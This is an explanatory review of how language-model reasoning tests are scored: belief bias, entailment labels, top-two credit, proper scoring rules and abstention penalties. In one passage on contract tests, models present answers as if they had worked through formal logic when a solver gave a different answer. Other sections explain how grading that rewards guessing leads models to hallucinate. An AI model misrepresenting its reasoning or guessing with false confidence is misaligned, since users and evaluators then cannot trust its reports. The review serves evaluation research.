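Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested here. The most recent studies date from the first half of 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may do considerably better.

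In 2025, models still showed a bias towards accepting statements they labelled true, and a small reasoning model was among them. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, repeated the random-text experiment and measured how much higher the rate of wrong acceptances was for statements the model labelled true than for other statements. They then trained the models on 11,000 examples, about half of them valid inferences from false premises. One of these inferences is that Steve Jobs was assassinated in London and therefore died in London. The model has to accept the inference even though both statements are false.

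| Model | Bias before (points) | With step-by-step reasoning | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 |

On inference pairs with well-known names swapped in, the training raised Llama 3 8B's score for separating inferences that follow from those that do not from 59 to 71 on a scale of 0 to 100. The training therefore did more than make the models reject everything. Step-by-step reasoning also reduced the bias, but it lowered this score from 59 to 55.

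**Invalid arguments.** A similar bias can affect how models judge syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. "All things with an engine need oil; cars need oil; therefore, cars have engines" has a true conclusion that does not follow from the premises. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 160 syllogisms to 14 models. They measured belief bias as the difference in accuracy between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and arguments where they conflict. The average gap was 10.8 points, with the best models below 2 and the worst at 46.9.

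The larger gaps may have little to do with belief. The researchers counted syllogisms as unbelievable if they used made-up words or had implausible conclusions, and the published totals imply that most of the syllogisms were of these two kinds.

| | Believable | Unbelievable or made-up |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 18 | 58 |
| Invalid | 20 | 64 |

Logic and plausibility agree in the 18 valid believable arguments and the 64 invalid unbelievable ones. A program that rejected every argument without reading it would get 64 of these 82 right, or 78%, but only 20 of the other 78, or 26%, which would give it a "belief bias" of 52 points. Some of the weaker models may appear biased simply because they rejected too many arguments. Separate accuracy figures for valid and invalid arguments within each column would show whether they did.

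Other invalid arguments sound reasonable because people often make them. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) includes the argument that if anyone who wants to drive a car must have a driver's licence, and you do not want to drive, then you do not need a licence. The conclusion does not follow, because you could need one for another reason. GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3 family accepted a different argument with a version of this mistake. These are selected examples of errors, so they do not show how common the problem is. But they illustrate a warning in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that if a test's labels record what most people accept, a model can score well by copying people's mistakes.

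**Claims and expectations.** Models can still mistake hopes and rumours for facts. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) reports that a system built on a language model often treated accusations and other reported claims as facts. So did a separate entailment classifier, which also tended to assume that expected events had happened. One of the texts says that a man anticipated cold weather on his trip, which doesn't establish that the weather was cold.

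**Missing information.** Neutral statements are difficult even in mathematical writing, where the wording should be precise. *Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models from 2023 and 2024 on 279 pairs, 93 for each label, written for the study and based on abstracts from a mathematics journal. The table shows three of the models.

| Model | Entailed, correct | Contradicted, correct | Neutral, correct | Neutral, labelled contradiction |
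|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 68.8% | 20.4% |
| Claude 3 | 92.5% | 95.7% | 84.9% | 8.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.6% | 96.8% | 48.4% | 35.5% |

When models mislabelled a neutral statement, they often called it a contradiction. In one example, the text says that an object has a certain property "in the nilpotent case", and the statement denies that the object is known to have it. Models often did not account for the condition and labelled the statement a contradiction. A test with only two labels, "follows" and "does not follow", would count this answer as correct, because a contradicted statement does not follow from the text either. Llama 3's accuracy on neutral statements would then rise from 48% to 84%, with no change in its answers.

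Newer models show the same weakness on contracts. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 610 pairs based on real confidentiality agreements. They gave the models their annotation guidelines and used a strict rule: a clause entails a statement only if it is logically impossible for the clause to be true and the statement false. The last three columns are calculated from the published error rates and the number of neutral pairs (295).

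| Model | Overall accuracy | Neutral, correct | Neutral, labelled entailment | Neutral, labelled contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.1% | 38% | 54% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 27% | 63% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 89% of the entailed and contradicted statements right, compared with 36% of the neutral ones. Some of its errors would be reasonable readings outside a logic test. For example, one clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". The researchers marked it as neutral on whether spoken information may count, though most readers would probably say it does.

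Wang and colleagues changed 71 labels from entailment to neutral because of their strict rule. Claude wrongly answered "entailment" on about 124 neutral pairs, so the stricter labels can explain at most 71 of those errors. The two annotators found the task hard and agreed on 81% of labels, with most disagreements between entailment and neutral.

The researchers then had each model translate the clause and the statement into formal logic, and used a separate program, called a solver, to check whether one followed from the other. With Claude's translations, wrong "entailment" answers on neutral pairs fell from 20.3% to 3.9% of all test pairs, and overall accuracy rose to 74.5%. The listed errors add up to only 12%, so about another 13% of the pairs apparently produced no usable answer.

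Accuracy was higher still, at 83.0%, when Claude gave the answer itself after writing the translation. But the models sometimes presented an answer as if they had worked through the logic, when the solver gave a different answer. For the other four models, the solver was less accurate than the plain prompt, mostly because their translations left out assumptions or the code was faulty.

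## What does top-two credit show on an entailment test?

With three labels, top-two accuracy measures only how often a model avoids ranking the correct label last. A random ranking scores 66.7%, and with two labels every model scores 100%. Even a perfect top-two score on three labels does not show that a model can tell what follows from a text.

### Equal scores, different mistakes

Suppose a test has 100 entailed, 100 neutral and 100 contradicted statements. The table shows how four invented models rank the labels from first to last, with E for entailment, N for neutral and C for contradiction.

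| Model | Entailed statements | Neutral statements | Contradicted statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | E, N, C | C, N, E | N, C, E |
| Q | N, E, C | E, N, C | C, N, E |
| Fixed order | E, N, C | E, N, C | E, N, C |
| Neutral first | N, E, C | N, then E or C equally often | N, C, E |

Model P labels every entailment correctly but always swaps neutral and contradiction. Model Q labels every contradiction correctly but always swaps entailment and neutral. In the last three columns below, neutral and contradiction count as a single answer, "does not follow".

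| Model | Single-answer accuracy | Top-two accuracy | Follows or not, all items | Entailed items | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Q | 33.3% | 100% | 33.3% | 0% | 50% |
| Fixed order | 33.3% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Neutral first | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7% | 0% | 100% |

P's swaps never change whether a statement is labeled as following, so P is always right about whether a statement follows. Q labels every entailed statement as not following and every neutral statement as following. It would get twice as many right by labeling every statement as not following.

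Top-two accuracy shows that Q's ranking depends on the statement, which single-answer accuracy does not show. The fixed order ranks the labels the same way for every statement, and its second-choice accuracy is 50%, which is chance. Q gives a different first answer for each true label, so someone who knew about the swap could correct all its mistakes, though someone who didn't would be badly misled.

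*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) gives real examples of older models making both mistakes. One text says Eduard Schulte was among the first to warn the Allies about the Holocaust, and the statement says he was the only one. The model answered "neutral" instead of "contradiction", as P would. Another text says a politician's brother was a novelist, and the statement says the brother was a novelist and a politician. The model answered "entailment" instead of "neutral", as Q would. A fact-checker relying on these answers would still reject the first statement but accept the second. If the correct label ranked second both times, top-two scoring would give both answers the same credit.

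### What to report instead

The simplest addition is a table of the labels the model ranked first and second for each true label. This table shows the difference between P and Q.

A tester who wants to know whether a statement follows can also add the probabilities of neutral and contradiction and compare the sum with the probability of entailment. With the earlier probabilities of 0.40 for entailment, 0.35 for neutral and 0.25 for contradiction, the sum is 0.60, so the answer changes from entailment to non-entailment. The two rules can disagree only when entailment ranks first with a probability between one third and one half. The top-label rule then accepts the statement and the sum rejects it. The choice of rule therefore barely mattered for McCoy and colleagues, whose models nearly always gave their top label a probability above one half.

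The top-label rule can also be inconsistent. It accepts a statement with an entailment probability of 0.40 when the other two labels have 0.35 and 0.25, but rejects one with an entailment probability of 0.45 when the others have 0.50 and 0.05. Under the summed rule, a higher entailment probability always counts as better evidence that the statement follows.

Both rules depend on a cut-off. A third measure avoids this by taking one entailed and one non-entailed statement at random and asking which has the higher entailment probability. Writing $e$ for the entailed statement's probability and $n$ for the other's, the score is

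$$P(e > n) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(e = n)$$

A score of 50% is chance, and 100% means that every entailed statement outranks every other one. (Statisticians also use Cliff's delta, which Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, defines as the chance that the first value is higher minus the chance that it is lower. Adding one and halving the result gives the score above.)

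Suppose the four models always give 0.6 to their first label, 0.3 to their second and 0.1 to their third.

| Model | Entailed against neutral | Entailed against contradicted | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Q | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Fixed order | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Neutral first | 75% | 100% | 87.5% |

The neutral-first model never accepts a statement, but its entailment probabilities rank the statements well. If the tester accepted any statement with an entailment probability above 0.2, the model's accuracy at judging whether statements follow would rise from 66.7% to 83.3%. Q and the fixed order both score 50% overall, so it helps to report their scores on neutral and contradicted statements separately.

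The pairwise score can be calculated from $d'$, the sensitivity measure used earlier for BERT on HANS, if the strength of evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of statement. The score is then the share of a standard normal curve below $d'/\sqrt{2}$. BERT's $d'$ of 1.48 on statements that appear as complete clauses corresponds to a pairwise score of about 85%, compared with an accuracy of 59.5%. Its $d'$ of 0.3 on statements that rearrange the text's words corresponds to 58%.

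### Why neutral often comes second

Recent models had the most trouble with neutral statements, and top-two credit may hide those errors. In *NOPE* (2021), researchers asked people how probable a statement was and converted the ratings to labels. High ratings became entailment, low ratings became contradiction, and ratings in between became neutral. A model that judged statements on a single scale like this would always rank neutral first or second, because neutral lies between the other two labels. It would therefore get top-two credit for every neutral statement, including those it wrongly labeled as entailed. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged statements this way, its score on neutral contract statements would rise from 36% to 100% under top-two scoring, with no change in its answers.

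People do not always use neutral as a middle value, though. *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* (2023) distinguishes annotators who find no strong reason for either entailment or contradiction from those who find strong reasons for both. In the second case, both labels might rank above neutral. The paper also reports that neutral was the most common label on items where agreement was below 80%, and the least common where everyone agreed.

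### Texts with two readings

The best argument for crediting two labels is that some statements have two correct ones. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk". It entails "A bird can talk" if "that can talk" describes the bird, but the label is neutral if the phrase describes the cage. A model that ranks entailment and neutral first and second has found both correct labels, but a test that accepts only one would mark the model wrong for ranking the other first, even though the choice between them is arbitrary.

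Liu and colleagues released AmbiEnt in 2023 to test how models handle ambiguous sentences. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) describes the dataset as giving the possible readings of each ambiguous sentence pair and the label for each reading. Researchers can therefore use it to check whether a model is less certain about pairs with several readings than about pairs with one.

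*Correct-Detect* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on 62 pairs of ambiguous and unambiguous items from AmbiEnt. When asked whether the text was ambiguous, the models recognised ambiguity in 0% to 21% of the ambiguous cases. They mostly answered as if the item were an ordinary entailment question. Both models are now old, and the sample is small. *Trick or Neat* (2025) found that simple classifiers trained on models' internal activity could reliably identify ambiguous sentences, so models may represent an ambiguity that they don't mention. A second-ranked label could also be a sign of that ambiguity, but only if the model ranks the label higher on ambiguous items than on similar unambiguous ones.

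### What people's second choices look like

People also disagree about sentences that are not obviously ambiguous. ChaosNLI, a 2020 dataset, has labels from 100 people for each of several thousand items. The four items below come from Choi and Madaan and colleagues.

| Text | Statement | E | N | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker thought that working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's. | The speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign best. | 66 | 32 | 2 |
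| Sorry but that's how it is. | That's how things are, with no apologies. | 48 | 12 | 40 |
| Experienced pilots guide these boats. | These boats lack experienced pilots. | 7 | 45 | 48 |
| Tourist offices can be very helpful. | Some tourist offices are very unhelpful. | 25 | 49 | 26 |

(The wording is shortened.)

An earlier, smaller group of annotators gave the first item its official label, neutral. Llama 3.1 405B answered "entailment" and got no credit, although two thirds of the 100 people gave the same answer. Under top-two scoring, a model can get credit despite a questionable official label like this one if it ranks that label second.

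Correcting the labels is a more direct remedy. When Madaan and colleagues replaced the official labels with the most common choice among the 100 people, 32% of the MNLI labels changed. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on those items rose from 57.7% to 67.5%, while Mixtral 8x7B's fell from 54.0% to 51.5%. Fewer labels would change on an ordinary test, because ChaosNLI uses items on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed.

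In the second item, entailment is the most common label, but 52 of the 100 people thought the statement did not follow. The top label and the summed votes therefore give opposite answers for people too. Neutral is the least common label, which would be hard to explain if everyone judged statements on a single scale.

People split almost evenly between neutral and contradiction on the pilots item, but 93 of them agree that the statement does not follow. A swap like P's is easy to excuse here. McCoy and colleagues used only two labels in HANS partly because of such cases. "The actor was helped by the judge" doesn't strictly rule out that the actor also helped the judge, but it suggests that the actor didn't, so either neutral or contradiction is defensible.

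For the tourist offices, contradiction is in second place, one vote ahead of entailment. The standard error of that gap is about seven votes, so another 100 people could easily reverse the order. *Threading the Needle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 items that appear in four datasets with different annotators. In the 90 comparisons between pairs of datasets, both ranked the labels in the same order only 43.3% of the time and gave identical shares 2.2% of the time. Some of this disagreement is due to small panels, since two of the datasets had only four or five annotators per item. A tester scoring a model against people's second choice needs a large panel and a clear gap between second and third place.

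### Do models rank labels as people do?

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, tested RoBERTa, an older language model, on the part of ChaosNLI that uses image captions. The model chose people's most common label on 74% of items and matched their ranking of all three labels on 62%. So when its first label was right, its second was right about 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This result is less impressive if people usually ranked neutral second, because a model could learn that pattern without understanding each item.

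Checking a model's probabilities against only the most common label is misleading. Suppose 60% of people choose entailment on every item, and a model gives it a probability of 0.60. Scored against the majority label, the model is right every time but only 60% confident, so its calibration error is 0.40. On the real data, a perfect predictor of people's label shares had an error of 0.25, worse than RoBERTa's 0.14.

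Madaan and colleagues compared the full label distributions of six models without instruction tuning with people's, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they do not overlap. Larger models came closer to people's labels than smaller ones, but they still differed from people much more than two groups of people differed from each other. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) likewise describes recent work in which the patterns of disagreement in models' labels only partly matched those in people's.

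Training a model to pick the majority label can widen the gap. In *SHALA-LLM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in several ways and tested it on ChaosNLI. A perfect match is again 0 in the last column.

| Training | Accuracy | Distance from people's label shares |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 0.375 |
| On the majority label | 69.9% | 0.477 |
| On the label shares | 73.6% | 0.192 |
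| On the label shares, with more weight on disputed items | 76.8% | 0.181 |

Training on majority labels improved the model's first answer but made its probabilities a worse guide to how people divide. Training on the share of people who chose each label improved both. The result comes from one small model, but it suggests that a more accurate model may not have more informative second choices.

Reasoning seems to affect the first label more than the others. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had seven open-weight models write out their reasoning on ChaosNLI items, then gave each model's reasoning to the others to finish. The source of the reasoning accounted for about 99% of the variation in accuracy. But the model that read the reasoning accounted for 71% of the variation in how closely the order of the labels matched people's on MNLI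 items, and 82% on the image-caption items. The second label may therefore reflect a model's existing tendencies more than the argument it read. However, once a model has named its answer, the order of the remaining labels may depend on very small probabilities.

### When does the second label deserve credit?

Disagreement alone does not make two labels right, because annotators also make mistakes. VariErr NLI, a set of 500 items from ChaosNLI, tries to separate the two. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) describes the procedure:

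1. Four annotators each choose one or more labels for an item and write a sentence explaining each choice.
2. All four then judge whether each explanation, including their own, plausibly supports its label.

A label that fails the second round is probably an error. *EVADE* (2025) points out that an item can have several valid labels and still receive mistaken ones. Chew and colleagues found that labels in the VariErr data varied with the item's difficulty, the annotator's habits and temporary lapses, such as those caused by tiredness. Credit for a second label is much easier to defend if other annotators have accepted the reason for it.

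Testers can't easily pick out disputed items from their wording. Choi found that negation, quantifiers such as "most" and related features explained only a few percent of the variation in disagreement on ChaosNLI. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers a wider range of labelling tasks, only one of six features, text length, had a statistically significant link to disagreement among people.

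Items with two valid labels may also be rare on ordinary tests. Williams and colleagues had an expert review 3,200 pairs from ANLI, a test written to fool models. The expert judged more than one label appropriate for about 3% of the pairs and the official label wrong for about another 3%. If a model scored 70% on such a test with one answer and 95% with two, ambiguity and wrong labels could account for at most about 6 of the 25 extra points. The remaining 19 would come from items where the official label was right and the model's first answer was wrong.

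One solution is to keep single-answer scoring for items with one valid label, and to require both labels in the top two for items where annotators have confirmed two. A random ranking would pass the second test only a third of the time. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on data on which annotators disagree, dropped single-label scores altogether. It scored systems on how closely they matched the annotators' label shares and how well they predicted each annotator's choices.

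Which two labels are valid also affects what a user needs to know. If they are neutral and contradiction, the statement does not follow under either label, so "does not follow" fully answers whether it follows. If they are entailment and neutral, as with the talking bird, the user needs to know that the text has two readings. A model that gives only its first label leaves that out, even when its second label is correct.

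## What do scoring rules reward, and when is top-two credit the wrong one?

Developers compare models by their test scores and sometimes train them on similar scores, so a scoring rule also creates an incentive. The rule rewards the reply with the highest expected score, assuming the model's probabilities are right. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to options A, B and C.

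| Reply | Single-answer credit | Full top-two credit | Half credit for second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| B, then A | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| A, then C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Single-answer credit rewards putting A first and gives nothing for the second answer. Full top-two credit rewards naming A and B in either order, so a model trained on it could put B first every time without losing credit. A user who read only the first answer would then get the right one 30% of the time instead of 50%. Half credit for the second answer rewards the right order, because swapping A and B lowers the expected credit by 0.1, the difference in credit (0.5) times the difference in probability (0.2).

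"I don't know" scores worst under all three rules, and would even if the three options were equally likely. That changes only if the rule penalizes errors. If a response loses 1 point when none of its listed answers is correct, A alone has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as "I don't know", and A and B together have an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

In general, with a penalty of $k$, one answer is worth giving if its probability is above $k/(1+k)$, and two are worth giving if their combined probability is above the same threshold. For the probabilities above, abstaining beats one answer once the penalty exceeds 1, but beats two answers only once the penalty exceeds 4. A penalty that discourages guessing under single-answer scoring may therefore be too small for top-two scoring. On three-option questions with a penalty of 1, random guessing loses a third of a point per question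 on average with one answer and gains a third of a point with two.

### Rules that reward honest probabilities

These rules use only the order of the probabilities, not their sizes. For answers A, B and C, the lists (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) always get the same top-two credit if the tie for second place goes to B, although the second list is barely more informative than a uniform guess.

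A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its true probabilities. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, describe the two best-known examples, the logarithmic score and the Brier score. For a question with several options, they are

$$\text{logarithmic} = -\ln p_c, \qquad \text{Brier} = \sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability given to the correct option, and $o_i$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. The next table gives the expected scores for three reports when A, B and C are correct 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

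| Reported probabilities | Top-two accuracy | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 80% | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 80% | 1.09 | 0.66 |
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 80% | 1.59 | 0.86 |

With two outcomes, it takes one line to prove that the Brier score is proper. Suppose an answer is correct with probability $p$ and the model reports a confidence of $q$. The squared error is $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is correct and $q^2$ if it is wrong, so the expected score is

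$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the squared term is zero only when $q = p$. If $p$ is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 0.5 gives 0.25 and claiming certainty gives 0.30.

Many plausible scoring rules don't give honest reports the highest average score. Suppose a model's score is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. When one of two outcomes has probability $p$ = 0.7, an honest report scores 0.58 on average, while claiming certainty in that outcome scores 0.70.

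Of the two proper scores, the Brier score has a maximum, but the logarithmic score is infinite if the model gave the correct answer a probability of zero. This difference matters when developers combine a proper score with a reward for correct answers. Damani and colleagues use the same reward that Wang, Ma and Liu used to train Qwen3 4B. It is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score for the stated confidence. If the model honestly states its probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, so a likelier answer always has a higher expected reward.

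If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, the expected reward at $p$ = 0.5 is −0.19. A model could earn 0 by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence. That would be more than the expected reward for an honest attempt at any question where its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Rewarding only correct answers gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37. With the Brier term added, accuracy was 62.1% and calibration error was 0.03. On six other tests, the calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.21 with the Brier term. As in the Qwen3 4B experiment, the reward covered confidence only in the final answer.

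### Stating the cost of a mistake

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same reasoning to the main AI benchmarks. They prove that if a correct answer earns 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, abstaining is never the best reply, whatever the model's probabilities. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked used this kind of grading.

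The paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that tests that reward guessing encourage models to hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods. It also argues that adding special tests for hallucination will not help much while the main tests still reward guessing. OpenAI's article about the paper, which has the same title, adds that no model can reach 100% accuracy, because some questions are unanswerable, but a model can avoid false answers by abstaining.

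Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$. The expected score of an answer is then

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is zero when $p = t$. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

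A later version, which *Nature* published in 2026, calls this an open rubric and assigns the points differently. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third scoring rule. The table shows all three rules at a threshold of 0.75.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| *Nature* version | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |

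Subtracting 0.75 from every score in the second row gives the third row, and multiplying the third row by four gives the first. The best reply is therefore the same under all three. But in the *Nature* version, a model that never answers scores 75%, so readers need to compare results with the threshold, not zero.

The question has to state the threshold because the best policy depends on it. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores higher than a bold one only when the penalty is high. A model that is told the penalty could in principle adapt and do best at every threshold. Some school exams already tell students the penalty for a wrong answer, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

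The open rubric is also closely related to the Brier score. Suppose a model answers whenever its confidence $q$ is above the threshold, and the tester averages its score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Under the version in the table's third row, a correct answer earns $q - q^2/2$ on average and a wrong one earns $-q^2/2$. Both are exactly half of Damani and colleagues' reward. Averaging over the full range tests the value of the model's confidence, not just whether it is on the right side of a single threshold.

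### Do models follow a stated rule?

The most direct objection is that models may not adjust to the scoring rule. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that is right 90% of the time and never abstains averages −9.1 points per question, while one that never answers gets 0.

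Those models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The *Nature* study found that models responded more to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that its four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they scored lower than if they had never answered.

Moon's own experiments show that a model that abstains often may be responding to the prompt's wording rather than following the rule. They tested 12 versions of small open models, taken from different stages of training, on 500 factual questions. With a stated threshold of 0.75, the models abstained 20% of the time on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, the threshold made almost no difference, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 *lowered* abstention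 by 0.8 percentage points.

Moon also applied the threshold outside the model. The models answered every question and then judged whether each answer was correct. Moon used graded answers to convert those judgements into probabilities, and kept only the answers whose probability was above the threshold.

| Threshold | Answered, with the "I abstain" line | Accuracy of those answers | Kept by the outside threshold | Accuracy of those answers |
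|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The outside threshold correctly kept fewer answers as the standard rose, but it depended on graded answers to similar questions. When Moon fitted the conversion on one set of trivia questions and used it on another set about less familiar subjects, a threshold of 0.75 did worse than never answering.

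These results weaken the case for relying on an instruction alone, but not the case for the scoring rule, which is supposed to give low scores to models that guess. Developers can also use the rule in training to change a model's behaviour. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on hard mathematics problems, giving it 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a fixed penalty for a mistake. The last three columns, calculated from their results, give points per 100 questions under different test penalties.

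| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Test penalty 0 | Test penalty 1 | Test penalty 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | 88.6 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | 87.6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 62.9 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Training with a penalty of 1 removed nearly half the mistakes and lowered the share of correct answers by only one percentage point. Each model did best under the penalty it was trained on. A single model that was told a different penalty each time responded only weakly to it and did not match the models trained on a single penalty. So far there is little evidence that one model could do best at every stated threshold, although the models in these experiments were small.

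The table also illustrates a second objection: someone has to choose the threshold, and that choice can decide which model wins. Kalai and colleagues accept that the thresholds may be somewhat arbitrary, since how much a mistake matters depends on the user and the task. Reporting results at several thresholds reduces this problem.

They also accept that "correct", "wrong" and "I don't know" are too few categories. For example, a model that gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 should abstain at a threshold of 0.75. The user then doesn't learn that the answer is A or B with a probability of 0.8, which could be enough to act on.

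### The Distributional Correctness Score

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, also thinks that a threshold discards too much. His alternative adds "I don't know" to the options and scores the whole set of probabilities:

$$\text{DCS} = (p_c - P_W)(1 - p_{\text{idk}})$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of the correct answer, $P_W$ is the total probability of all the wrong answers and $p_{\text{idk}}$ is the probability of "I don't know". Certainty in the correct answer scores 1, certainty in a wrong one scores −1 and complete abstention scores 0.

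In his main example, two models both give 40% to the correct answer, C.

| | A | B | C | D | "I don't know" | DCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% | (0.40 − 0.59) × 0.99 = −0.188 |
| Second model | 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% | (0.40 − 0.21) × 0.61 = 0.116 |

Both models rank C first, so both get full credit under single-answer and top-two scoring. The new score is higher for the second model because most of its remaining probability is on "I don't know". The first model's second-ranked answer is wrong, and a user might act on it.

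A tester can multiply $P_W$ by a weight to make errors more costly. With a weight of 3, a confident answer is worth giving only if its chance of being right is above 75%, as under an open rubric with that threshold. (The formal definition does not allow a weight above 1 unless the weight on $p_c$ rises too, but Burns uses this one as an example.)

Burns says the score is deliberately not a proper scoring rule. This has serious consequences if a developer trains a model on it. Suppose answers A, B and C are correct with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

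| Report | Expected DCS (higher is better) | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.08 | 0.54 |
| Certain of A: 1, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | not defined |

The honest report scores worse than abstaining, and false certainty scores best. In general, a model maximises its expected score by putting all its probability on the most likely answer if that answer's probability is above 0.5, and on "I don't know" if it is below 0.5. Different kinds of hedging receive different scores, but a model never does better by hedging.

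Burns replies that test questions have fixed answers, so it makes no sense to ask how often each option is correct. But a model with limited information can still be right on 60% of the questions where it reports 0.6, and a user benefits from knowing that. Damani and colleagues note that a predictor can be uncertain about an outcome that is already settled.

The score also depends heavily on the number of options. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the options and "I don't know" gets 0 with two options, −0.32 with four and −0.66 with ten. Burns tested six small models on 12 benchmarks, and on half of the benchmarks every model had a negative average. He interprets this as a sign that the models have strong tendencies to hallucinate.

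Some of those scores are close to what equal probabilities would produce. DialoGPT-Medium, an old dialogue model, averaged 0.00 on PIQA (two options), −0.34 on MMLU (four) and −0.62 on MMLU-Pro (up to ten). A model can therefore get a negative score by spreading probability almost evenly across the options, without being particularly confident in a wrong answer. The score is more useful for comparing models on the same test than for judging how serious the problem is.

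### Lists that vary in length

For a user who wants candidate answers, always allowing two wastes the second place on easy questions and may allow too few on hard ones. Suppose a test has equal numbers of two kinds of four-option question.

| | Probabilities | Correct answer in the top two | List with every option above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98, 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 99% | 1 option, 98% |
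| Hard | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 70% | 3 options, 90% |
| Average | | 84.5% | 2 options, 94% |

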